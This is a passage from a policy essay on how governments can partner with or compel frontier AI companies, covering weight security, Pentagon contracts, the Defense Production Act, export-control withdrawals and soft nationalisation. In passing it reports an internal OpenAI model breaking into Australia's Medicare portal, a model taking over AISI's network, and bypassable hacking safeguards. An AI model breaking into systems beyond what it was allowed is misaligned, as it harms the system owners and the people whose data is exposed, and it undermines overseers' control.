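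Companies keep the details of their defences secret, so it is difficult to say where they stood in late 2026. An undated forum summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most of them at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research. That may be out of date, but when Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which appeared in 2026, was a first version of the detailed requirements. This suggests that SL5 was still a goal for the industry.

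AI may also have made RAND's security levels harder to reach. RAND sized the attackers at each level on the assumption that they have to pay people, but GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's unguarded network for a median cost of $168. A criminal gang may soon be able to afford attacks that used to take a state's staff, at least against networks that nobody is watching. A company that met SL3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since might not meet it now.

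Even perfect protection for the weights would not protect the methods behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A later RAND report applies the five security levels to these methods. A thief who had them would still need to train a model, so the loss would be less immediate than losing the weights. But an engineer who changes jobs can take the methods along without copying a file.

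### What companies would give in return

In a partnership, the government would first ask companies for staff and computing time for work that makes no profit. Few people can train a frontier model, and companies outbid each other for them. Chips are also scarce. If a company needs both for its next product, a government study of an enemy weapon will tend to get whatever is left. The contract should therefore state how many engineers and how much computing time the government will get, and who has the final say if a commercial project needs them too.

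Evaluators also need access to models, including those that a company uses only internally, like the one behind Australia's Medicare breach. CSET would go further and ask companies to describe how each model should behave and to give outsiders enough evidence to judge whether the companies follow their own safety plans. Employees could tell a government body such as CAISI when their company broke its promises, and independent researchers would have legal protection when they tested models without the company's approval.

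Zelikow and colleagues raise two more possible duties. One concerns which services a company must offer to the many businesses and countries that want advanced AI, and which it must withhold. The other would prevent a company from using public support to gain an unfair advantage over its rivals. For example, if a government paid for a secure data centre and gave its operator early warning of cyberattacks, the operator could advertise itself as the only safe supplier, even though its safety came from public support.

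### Should the secret work have its own company?

A developer could put its government work into a separate subsidiary, as AT&T did at Sandia. Officials could see more easily what they were paying for, and strict security rules could apply only to the subsidiary's staff. If the parent company later had a dispute with the government, the subsidiary could be easier to transfer to a new owner.

Zelikow and colleagues worry about the cost and management of such subsidiaries, and this objection is stronger for frontier AI than it was for Sandia. Bomb designs changed over years, but a subsidiary whose best model was six months old might be studying an outdated threat. It would need a constant supply of models and advice from the parent, which would undo much of the separation. Ambitious engineers might also avoid working there if they expected to fall behind their colleagues.

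For most companies, a security-cleared team in a guarded building would probably be enough, with separate accounts to show whether public money was being spent on commercial work. A full subsidiary makes more sense for a large, permanent task, such as running a government-owned laboratory that uses models from several developers.

### The deals that governments have actually made

The clearest recent examples are American military contracts, although they mostly concern the armed forces' own use of AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department's digital office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reports that the contracts would run for two years under a flexible type of prototype agreement, outside the standard procurement rules.

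These are modest sums for a frontier company. RAND cites an estimate that Google spent nearly $200 million training its 2023 model Gemini Ultra, so each contract would have covered the training of one such model at most. Two years is also less than half the time SL5 might take. Contracts of this size can buy access and some engineers' time, but they can't pay for the investments Zelikow and colleagues have in mind.

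More than 400 pages of contract records became public in September 2026 after a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four agreements provided for companies and the military to exchange information. The records also covered risk forecasting and tabletop exercises, in which participants rehearse a crisis. OpenAI later agreed to place its engineers with military units, including combat commands.

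Some of these terms would suit AI defence. Much of an evaluator's work is forecasting risks and sharing information, and embedded engineers could help officials understand an unfamiliar model. But the contracts' stated purpose was to improve military advantage and decision-making. The government blacked out the whole oversight section of OpenAI's amended agreement, so the public cannot tell who checks the work.

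A contract for AI defence should say where testers may use models that rarely refuse requests, and for what purpose. Evaluators need such models because an enemy would remove the safeguards, but the same models could be dangerous in everyday military use. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it.

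The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was also about how the models could be used. Anthropic says the talks about classified networks failed because the department would not accept contractual bans on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to The Intercept, a federal judge overturned the department's "supply-chain risk" label in late August 2026. A separate contract for AI defence could reduce the damage from such disputes, because a company could refuse to help choose bombing targets and still help to find out what an enemy's model could do.

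On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with AI companies for its classified systems, but Anthropic was not among them. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists the seven as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection AI. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) put the number at eight and criticised the department for giving "virtually no details" of the terms. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the government secured any of the duties described above or simply bought software.

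#### The Genesis Mission

In the Genesis Mission, an American programme to use AI in science, the companies are giving resources to the government. President Trump launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy, and more than 15 agencies have since joined. By July 2026 the government had announced more than $5 billion for it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The agencies contribute research grants, scientific data and laboratories.

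Companies take part through a consortium set up in February 2026. That July, the Department of Energy (2026) reported that consortium members had committed more than $800 million, including computing time, AI models, expertise and some direct funding. In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million.

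The October pledge was three times the combined maximum of the four Pentagon contracts. But $1 billion in credits may cost a company much less than $1 billion in cash, because it may value the credits at the price it charges customers, and spare computing time costs much less than that to provide. Scientists who build their work around one supplier's tools may also find it hard to switch when the credits run out.

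Companies can gain in other ways. Wilkinson reports that large teams had to include a private partner to apply for $293 million in Genesis funding, and that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 team awards. The pledges may be sincere, but this suggests that companies will donate a great deal when the work advertises their products and may lead to sales. Studying a hostile state's pathogen model offers neither benefit, so it would probably need a paid contract.

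The consortium's use of an outside administrator is still worth copying. TechWerx, which the non-profit RTI International operates for the Department of Energy, runs the consortium and its working groups. Rival companies may cooperate more easily through an outside administrator than through one of themselves. For AI defence, the administrator would need much stronger protection for secrets than a science programme does.

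### Railways: a duty to serve everyone

American law has long imposed duties on businesses that others cannot do without. A common carrier, such as a railway, must carry goods for the public on fair terms. In 1887 Congress required railways to publish their rates, charge reasonable prices and give no customer an undue preference.

Fair prices were hard to enforce when a railway also owned coal mines, because it had a reason to overcharge or delay its competitors' coal. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced. But in 1909 the Supreme Court left a serious gap in the ban by deciding that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it merely owned shares. Only later cases narrowed that gap. An AI company could similarly favour a subsidiary that was separate on paper, so regulators would have to look at who controlled it.

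In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal propose reviving both rules. They would separate chip makers, cloud companies and model developers, and require each to serve customers without favouritism. Google is all three, so full separation would break it up, which is a much bigger step than a defence partnership needs.

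A duty to serve everyone would also be dangerous, because it would include the attackers Anthropic meant to keep out when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Railways again offer a partial answer, because special safety rules applied to explosives. An AI company could publish the conditions for using its riskiest models and apply them equally. A hospital that met the conditions would get access even if it bought its other software from a rival.

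### Aircraft makers and airlines in 1934

In the early 1930s one group of companies owned Boeing, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and the airlines that became United. Like other airlines, United depended heavily on government contracts to carry mail. When Boeing developed a fast new airliner, the 247, the group's airlines took the first 60. Their competitor TWA could not get the 247 quickly and asked other manufacturers for a better plane.

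The Air Mail Act of 1934 barred airlines that carried mail from owning a stake in an aircraft maker. Congress passed it after a scandal over how officials had shared out the mail contracts. United's parent split into three companies: Boeing, United Air Lines and a manufacturer that kept Pratt & Whitney.

The law used public money as leverage, and a government could do the same in AI. It could make a defence contract conditional on a few specific promises, such as giving rival developers fair access to a cloud built partly with public money. Companies that disliked the terms could decline the contract.

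But the airliner is weak evidence for separation. Douglas built the DC-1 at TWA's request and first flew it in 1933, and its descendant the DC-3 soon dominated air travel. Competition had therefore beaten the favoured aircraft before Congress acted. This was possible because another company could design an airliner in about a year. A new company would struggle to build a frontier AI model that quickly, so an unfair advantage could last longer.

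### AT&T and its open patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, from its equipment maker, Western Electric. During the Korean War, the Defense Department asked for the case to be delayed because AT&T was busy with military work. In 1953 the Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote to the Attorney General that breaking off Western Electric would harm the country's vital interests. Congressional investigators later found that AT&T had helped prepare the letter.

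The settlement of 1956 kept AT&T whole but barred it from most businesses other than telephone services, although it could still work for the government. The Defense Department had helped its supplier escape a break-up, which is what critics of AI partnerships fear. But the settlement also required AT&T to let almost any American company use its existing patents for free, and these covered some of the best technology of the century, including the transistor.

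In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of the 1956 settlement, which gave other companies free access to 7,820 AT&T patents. More than half of these patents had their main use outside telecommunications. The economists matched them with other companies' patents of the same age and technical field that inventors had cited about equally often before the lawsuit. They then counted how often new patents from other companies cited each group. If free access encouraged people to build on AT&T's inventions, citations to its patents should have risen faster after 1956 than citations to the matched patents.

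They did, and an earlier version of the study, from 2017, put the increase at about 17% over the first five years. Young and small companies were responsible for most of it. The free patents helped newcomers in markets that AT&T did not control, but there was no increase in telecommunications equipment, the market that the lawsuit was about. AT&T still bought from Western Electric, so a rival with a better telephone switch had almost nobody to sell it to.

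Citations are an imperfect measure because an inventor may cite a patent without relying on it. The matching also cannot rule out every other difference between AT&T's inventions and the rest. The contrast between industries makes the finding more convincing, because a general trend toward citing AT&T would probably have appeared in telecommunications too.

A government could ask its AI partners to share defensive tools, tests and security methods on similar terms. Small companies might use them in hospitals or factories, which the big developers know less well. The government could not ask for model weights to be shared this way, because free access to a dangerous model's weights would arm attackers, whereas a free patent licence reveals no secret, since the patent is already public. The AT&T study also suggests that sharing tools alone would not create new rivals at the frontier while a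 few companies still controlled the computing power and the customers.

### SEMATECH: paying rivals to cooperate

In the 1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in making memory chips, and the Pentagon worried about relying on foreign suppliers. In 1987 fourteen American chip makers, including Intel and IBM, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. The government gave SEMATECH about $100 million a year through the Defense Department, and the members together paid about the same and lent it engineers.

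SEMATECH's members would not reveal their best production secrets to each other. The consortium soon concentrated on helping the companies that made chip-making machines, since every member wanted better machines and few sold them. Some smaller chip makers stayed out because they found the membership fees too high. T.J. Rodgers, who ran one of them, complained that the consortium used public money to give large companies an early claim on new equipment. Government funding ended in 1996 at SEMATECH's suggestion.

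American chip makers recovered during these years, and many people gave SEMATECH some of the credit. *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) examined whether SEMATECH had changed what its members did. It used the published accounts of American chip companies to compare research spending, as a share of sales, at members and non-members before and after 1987. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between companies and for industry-wide changes in a given year.

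A study of the SEMATECH consortium tested two explanations for it. The first was that companies do too little research because competitors can copy the results, so SEMATECH would commit them to do more and a subsidy could be justified. The second was that companies waste money by duplicating research, so SEMATECH would let them share it and spend less. The second explanation fitted better. Members spent about $300 million a year less on research in total, or roughly 9%, than they otherwise would have. The study found no clear effect on their investment or productivity.

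If the members saved that much by working together, they might have done so without the government's $100 million. The study doesn't settle this, because the companies that joined were larger and may have been changing for other reasons. Spending is also a poor measure of research quality and of the benefits to machine makers and the armed forces.

Security for model weights may be the best subject for an AI version of SEMATECH, because every developer needs protection from foreign spies and none gains much by developing it alone. Companies should pay for the measures that mainly protect their business, and public money should cover only the extra cost of reaching SL5. Membership would need to be affordable for small developers. Otherwise, the largest companies would get the state's help and could then tell customers that their smaller rivals were unsafe.

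### Would a partnership entrench the largest companies?

Sitaraman and Pascal think the greater danger is dependence. A government with only one supplier faces high prices and poor service, and the supplier's owner may refuse to help over a political disagreement. Their example is Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network and limited Ukraine's use of it during the war with Russia. Contracts can increase this dependence, because each year of work gives the supplier more knowledge that its competitors lack.

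The defence market gives some support to this concern. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI*, Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. But both were start-ups that challenged older defence companies, so their growth also shows that newcomers can win government work.

Sitaraman and Pascal propose "public AI" to reduce the government's dependence on companies. The government would own data centres, hire its own experts and develop models for public purposes, alongside a regulated private industry. They argue that a state with its own capacity could judge contractors' offers better and do the work itself if the offers were poor. They also trust public officials more than executives to be the first to handle the most dangerous models, because officials answer to elected leaders and governments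 have long experience of guarding weapons and secrets.

They think existing public programmes don't go far enough, and they criticise a pilot scheme to give researchers computing power because it relies on contributions from the big AI companies. The Genesis Mission has since repeated that pattern on a much larger scale. A laboratory that gets its computing power from Nvidia and OpenAI may do excellent science, but it would be badly placed to replace either of them.

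Zelikow and colleagues reply that governments will need the companies anyway, so they should want them to thrive. A government that needs the best available model cannot rely on a weak supplier, and taxes could not replace the investment lost if rules scared away private investors. Sitaraman and Pascal cite co-author Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, as a supporter of self-regulation. But he and his colleagues suggest in the essay that favoured companies might have to accept limits on integration and duties like those of a common carrier.

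The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both want competition among private companies and would invest in public laboratories. Sitaraman and Pascal have the better argument about bargaining power, while Zelikow and colleagues are more realistic about who can build frontier models. Sitaraman and Pascal answer the complaint about cost by pointing to the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings, but those programmes did not have to outbid several rich companies for the same engineers every few months.

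A government's own AI capacity can be useful even if it doesn't match that of the leading developers. Government experts who can retrain an open-weight model and run a secure data centre would know when a company was exaggerating the difficulty or price of a job. They could also keep most defensive work going for some months if a supplier withdrew. To make that possible, the government should own its tests and data and be able to use them with models from at least two developers. These terms are far easier to get in a first contract than after years of relying on one company.

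## How far should governments compel companies?

A contract binds only companies that choose to sign it. If a developer refuses to lend its engineers or show testers an unreleased model, a government can offer better terms, give up or compel it by law. US law provides several ways to compel companies, and in 2026 the US government tried some of them on AI companies.

| Option | What the government can demand | What a company risks by refusing |
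|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Whatever the company has promised | Embarrassment and official displeasure |
| Contracts | Whatever the contract says, at an agreed price | The contract |
| Reporting orders | Records, test results and other information | Fines or prosecution |
| Priority orders | Goods and services ahead of other customers | Fines or prosecution |
| Licensing | A pause until officials give permission | Penalties for releasing the model anyway |
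| Public ownership | The company's property, in return for compensation | Its owners can only go to court |

A licence that takes a week to obtain may burden a developer less than a priority order that ties up half its chips for a year, so the options do not get steadily harsher. None of them can stop engineers from resigning, even on the day the government takes over their employer.

### The Defense Production Act

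Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could get industry to supply what national defence required. Presidents have since used it for products as varied as missiles and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Three of the Act's original seven titles are still in force.

Under Title I, the compulsory part, the president can order a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before its other orders, and can allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Zelikow and colleagues think this would let the government claim electricity, software and Nvidia's chips for AI defence, or pool the computers of several companies, if the market was too slow to provide them.

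A priority order works less well for something nobody makes yet. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can turn down an order for a product it does not supply. No developer sells a model deliberately made harmful for a defensive study. A developer could therefore argue that the government may demand priority access to its existing models but may not order it to train a new one. No court has settled this for AI.

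Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Critics thought he was stretching a law about industrial production, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before any court had ruled on its legality. A similar demand could still be useful, because companies could comply with little effort and officials would learn which models exist.

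The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists what Title III of the Defense Production Act allows: loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. A company can decline any of these. Zelikow and colleagues quote a Title III provision about moving new technologies from commercial research into defence, and they write that it gives the president "coercive powers" to make companies take part, but the statute doesn't support this. The power to compel companies is in Title I, which the essay describes correctly on its next page.

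The mistake matters because the essay treats this provision as enough to establish the whole partnership. The provision could pay for a partnership, but Congress normally has to approve purchases and subsidies above $50 million for any one industrial shortfall. The president can waive this requirement in a national emergency. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. A similar sum would pay for a great deal of model testing, but not for a new frontier model every few months.

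#### Has Congress renewed the act?

Most of the act's powers will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026. A single sentence in a temporary spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then changed that date to 11 December. The House passed the bill on 1 September and the president signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

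According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies cannot give priority to new contracts during a lapse, but companies must still carry out existing ones. A few of the act's provisions never expire, including one that lets competing companies make voluntary agreements at the government's request, with some protection from antitrust lawsuits. The government could therefore still use the part of the act best suited to willing partners after its power to compel priority for new contracts had lapsed.

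A reform bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the rest to September 2031. It would make compulsion harder by allowing priority orders only after the government had declared a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also make it easier to pay companies, by raising the amount of unspent money the act's fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion and removing the need for Congress to approve large purchases. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

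### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, and ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers continued to run the mills, now on the government's behalf. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which did nothing, and the companies sued.

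The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the steel mills had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither gave it to Truman. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power for labour disputes in 1947. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property at the time, but the government's lawyers said the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis.

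Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since had more influence. Jackson argued that a president's power is strongest when acting with Congress's authority, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when acting against Congress's wishes.

Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953, so a president who tried to seize an AI company under the act today would have an even weaker case than Truman had when he seized the steel mills. Congress could still nationalise an AI company by law, but it would have to pay the owners, and some frontier developers belong to corporations worth more than a trillion dollars. The steel ruling restricts a president much less when an existing statute already grants some of the authority, as the export control laws do.

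### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government also has power as a customer. The Defense Department showed this in its dispute with Anthropic over contractual limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

The department had a reasonable argument that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a supplier with a veto might use it in the middle of a war. But the department could have bought its models elsewhere, and it soon did. OpenAI signed an agreement to supply classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

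In February 2026 the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Ending the contract would have been an ordinary commercial decision, but the label also threatened Anthropic's business with every other military contractor. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. A court overturned it in late August.

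Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply. Doing so would have tested whether a priority order can override a supplier's conditions of use or only its delivery schedule. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were part of its regular terms of sale.

The dispute was about the armed forces' use of AI, but it affects AI defence because the same companies supply both. Developers learned from it that refusing one government contract could endanger unrelated business. The courts protected Anthropic, but they took about six months, and a smaller company might not have survived that long.

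### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreigners from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had shut both down worldwide by midnight, according to *The Fable Fiasco* by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, that Fable's safeguards against hacking could be bypassed. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Transformer concludes that officials chose export controls because they would stop everyone, including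 Americans, from using the model.

The order made no exception for allies. A British engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office lost access just as a Russian one would have, and the order's wording also covered AISI's testers in London. The department later relaxed the rule for Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

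Access to Mythos then depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality. This would suit a coalition much better, because Washington could add an allied institute to the list without checking each tester's nationality. But Washington would still decide who was on the list. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing them.

The legal authority most likely came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Just Security, an online journal on national security law, the act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making machines to China. Congress also exempted most export control decisions from the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies,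 so companies have fewer ways to fight these decisions in court.

It is less clear that an export took place. Each answer to a foreign customer could in theory release controlled technology, but the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the models themselves and no particular answers. The department might have had a stronger legal case if it had put the models on its list of controlled goods. Rozenshtein (2026) judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

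The R Street Institute objects that export controls depend on physical checkpoints. An inspector can track a shipment of chips by serial number, but has no similar way to track a service that millions of people use over the internet. The June order also took the models away from people who could have used them to find and fix flaws in their own software.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. The company had planned to release it to everyone at once, but at the government's request it began with "a small group of trusted partners" and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

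The delay lasted 12 days, and no known order required it. The agencies had not yet finished the voluntary framework that Trump had called for on 2 June. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment two weeks earlier. That is a fair inference, but a company can also agree to a short delay because it wants good relations with a large customer or shares the government's concern. Neither side has published what officials learned from the delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made anyone safer.

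### Is this licensing without a statute?

Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission to release a product. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration in effect created one, although no single step did so. Officials were setting the standard, influencing who got a model early and deciding when the public could have it. The think tank mainly fears favouritism. In its example, a president secretly approves early access for one party's national committee before an election and denies it to the other's.

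Anthropic and many people who work on AI safety want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Transformer shares that aim but calls the June intervention the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. If officials had applied a published standard beforehand, Anthropic could have repaired the safeguard or postponed the launch before customers came to rely on the model.

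The administration denies that it licenses AI, and the June order rules out mandatory licences. Trump rejected a draft with a 90-day review because he thought it would hold back innovation, and accepted one of 30 days. The administration can add that Congress passed the export control law and that officials first asked Anthropic to pause and only then compelled it. Its allies deny that the dispute with the Pentagon had anything to do with the decision.

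Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that Trump could not have created a mandatory licence without a law to support it, and his order does not rely on one. The reviews therefore depend on companies' cooperation. The largest companies may gain from them, because developers help officials choose the "trusted partners", which gives established companies a say in who gets the best models first.

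The critics are right about the effect in June and July, when two of the leading developers could not offer their newest models to the public until the government agreed. The administration has a better argument about the law, at least for Anthropic, because an export licence is different from permission to release a model at home. VandeHei's report that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several models suggests that the arrangement has lasted, but this is hard to confirm because the reviews are secret.

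The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace this arrangement with an explicit power to restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose each use of the power, the company could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the president. The Center describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this. The Brennan Center suggests an independent authority and warns that testing also requires staff. CISA, one of the three agencies designing the reviews, has lost a third of its staff under Trump.

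### The White House Accord

The administration has also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists six companies that must now act on the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

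These promises are easier to check than most because they have dates. By January, a company will either have an auditor or not. But the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, and an auditor may be lenient with a client who can choose another. Financial auditors have the same problem, which is why American law has a separate board inspect them.

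The Accord doesn't let the government demand anything beyond what the companies promised. A company that falsely claimed in public to have kept its promises might face a case for deceiving consumers. The government's only other leverage is its contracts, its export controls and the memory of what happened in June.

### OpenAI's proposal for a federal law

On the day that Trump signed the June order, OpenAI published its own plan for binding rules, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This is the plan, described earlier, under which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. It would give the government considerable power to find things out and very little to stop anything:

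- Developers would have to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety plans, protect unreleased weights and report serious incidents.
- An independent auditor would check each large developer every year.
- Assessors certified by CAISI would also make regular checks, including on models that a company uses only internally and on how far AI is speeding up its own development.
- Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and how they responded.
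- Companies that broke the rules on transparency, reporting and safety would face enforceable penalties.

The plan builds on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress would adopt their common requirements and override state laws on the same risks, so OpenAI would have one set of rules instead of many and no state could set stricter ones. Just Security's article adds that such rules help the biggest companies borrow the government's authority and keep competitors out, although OpenAI would apply them only to the most capable systems.

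Its incident rule also has a gap because it covers only "deployed models", and the OpenAI model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal 16 days later was internal. The regular checks might have revealed that the company was using such a model, though not necessarily in time to warn anyone.

A leading developer has asked Congress to compel it to accept testing, audits and penalties. This weakens the assumption that companies will cooperate only if the government leaves them alone. A company may prefer a predictable duty that also binds its rivals, rather than a voluntary system in which demands can arrive without warning.

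### Will control grow by steps?

Some researchers expect "soft nationalisation", in which the government gradually gains control of frontier AI through rules, contracts and conditions while the companies remain privately owned. Full nationalisation would transfer ownership to the state.

The argument starts from the US government's long-standing aim of staying ahead militarily and technologically. As AI matters more for national security, officials will want more say over it, and they will respond to each new worry with the least disruptive measure that works. They might begin by monitoring developers, then vet employees or customers, and later control how companies use their chips or place officials on their boards. Full nationalisation would come last, if at all, because it would be enormously expensive, disrupt companies that build AI into their other products, and conflict with a widespread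 American belief in competition.

Some people who accept most of this argument think it underestimates what a frightened government would do. If American leaders believed that superintelligence was close and would decide the balance of power, they would probably find the money and pass the laws needed to take over the companies. The reply is that government ownership might add little by then, because the government could already control the uses of AI that worried it most.

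Events in 2026 partly fit this account. In May the government was testing models by agreement. By the end of June it had forced one company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to delay a release. A secret review framework and the Accord followed. The government has also bought stakes in other strategic industries, including about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025.

But several of these controls did not last. The Commerce Department's restrictions ended after 19 days, a court overturned the Pentagon's label, and within about three weeks the White House dropped its request to withhold new models from AISI. So far the government has intervened in short episodes, often backing down when the alarm passed or the drawbacks became obvious.

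#### The case for willing partners

Zelikow and colleagues argue that American partnerships should not rely too heavily on "nationalization or blunt coercion". They want a company to be able to flourish if it performs well. They describe the government's power to commandeer chips with some approval, but they argue that the work depends on a few skilled people. The government can use a priority order to get chips before other customers, but it cannot force an engineer to think hard about an enemy's weapon.

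Belfield's allied project also relies on agreement, and Belfield warns that strict government conditions would put off recruits. Some historical evidence supports this view, since even in wartime the US government accepted many of DuPont's terms.

Companies also volunteer information that officials would not know to ask for, such as the developers' warning about encryption in the summer of 2026. A reporting order would have produced that warning only if someone in government had already thought of the danger.

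#### What would count as evidence?

| What to watch | Would support soft nationalisation | Would support willing partnership |
|---|---|---|
| A control introduced in a crisis | It stays and spreads to other companies | It ends, and the companies keep cooperating |
| A company that refuses a request | The government punishes it in unrelated business | It loses only that contract |
| What companies provide | Mostly what orders and conditions specify | Warnings and staff time that nobody could have ordered |
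| Ownership and management | Officials gain shares, board seats or vetoes | Officials pay for work and leave management alone |

The evidence from 2026 on refusal favours soft nationalisation, because of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The evidence on what companies provide favours willing partnership, but less strongly than it seems, because a company that has watched the government force a rival's best models off the market may volunteer information out of fear. Britain provides clearer evidence, since developers there have given unreleased models to an institute that cannot delay a release, though they may hope that cooperation will put off stricter laws.

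The Accord will provide another test in early 2027. If a company misses a deadline and then has trouble with an export licence, it will be hard to call the Accord voluntary. The case for willing partners will look much stronger if the companies hire demanding auditors and publish awkward findings without such pressure.

Governments can compel some kinds of help from companies and pay for others. Compulsion works best when officials can say exactly what they want, such as an incident report, access for testers or a short pause in a release. A law could require all of these from every frontier developer, with published rules and a right of appeal. Building a harmful model for study or designing a countermeasure takes skill and goodwill, so governments should pay for this work and let companies refuse it. A law that allows a pause should also exempt named testers in allied institutes from it,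 because they may be best able to tell whether the danger is real.
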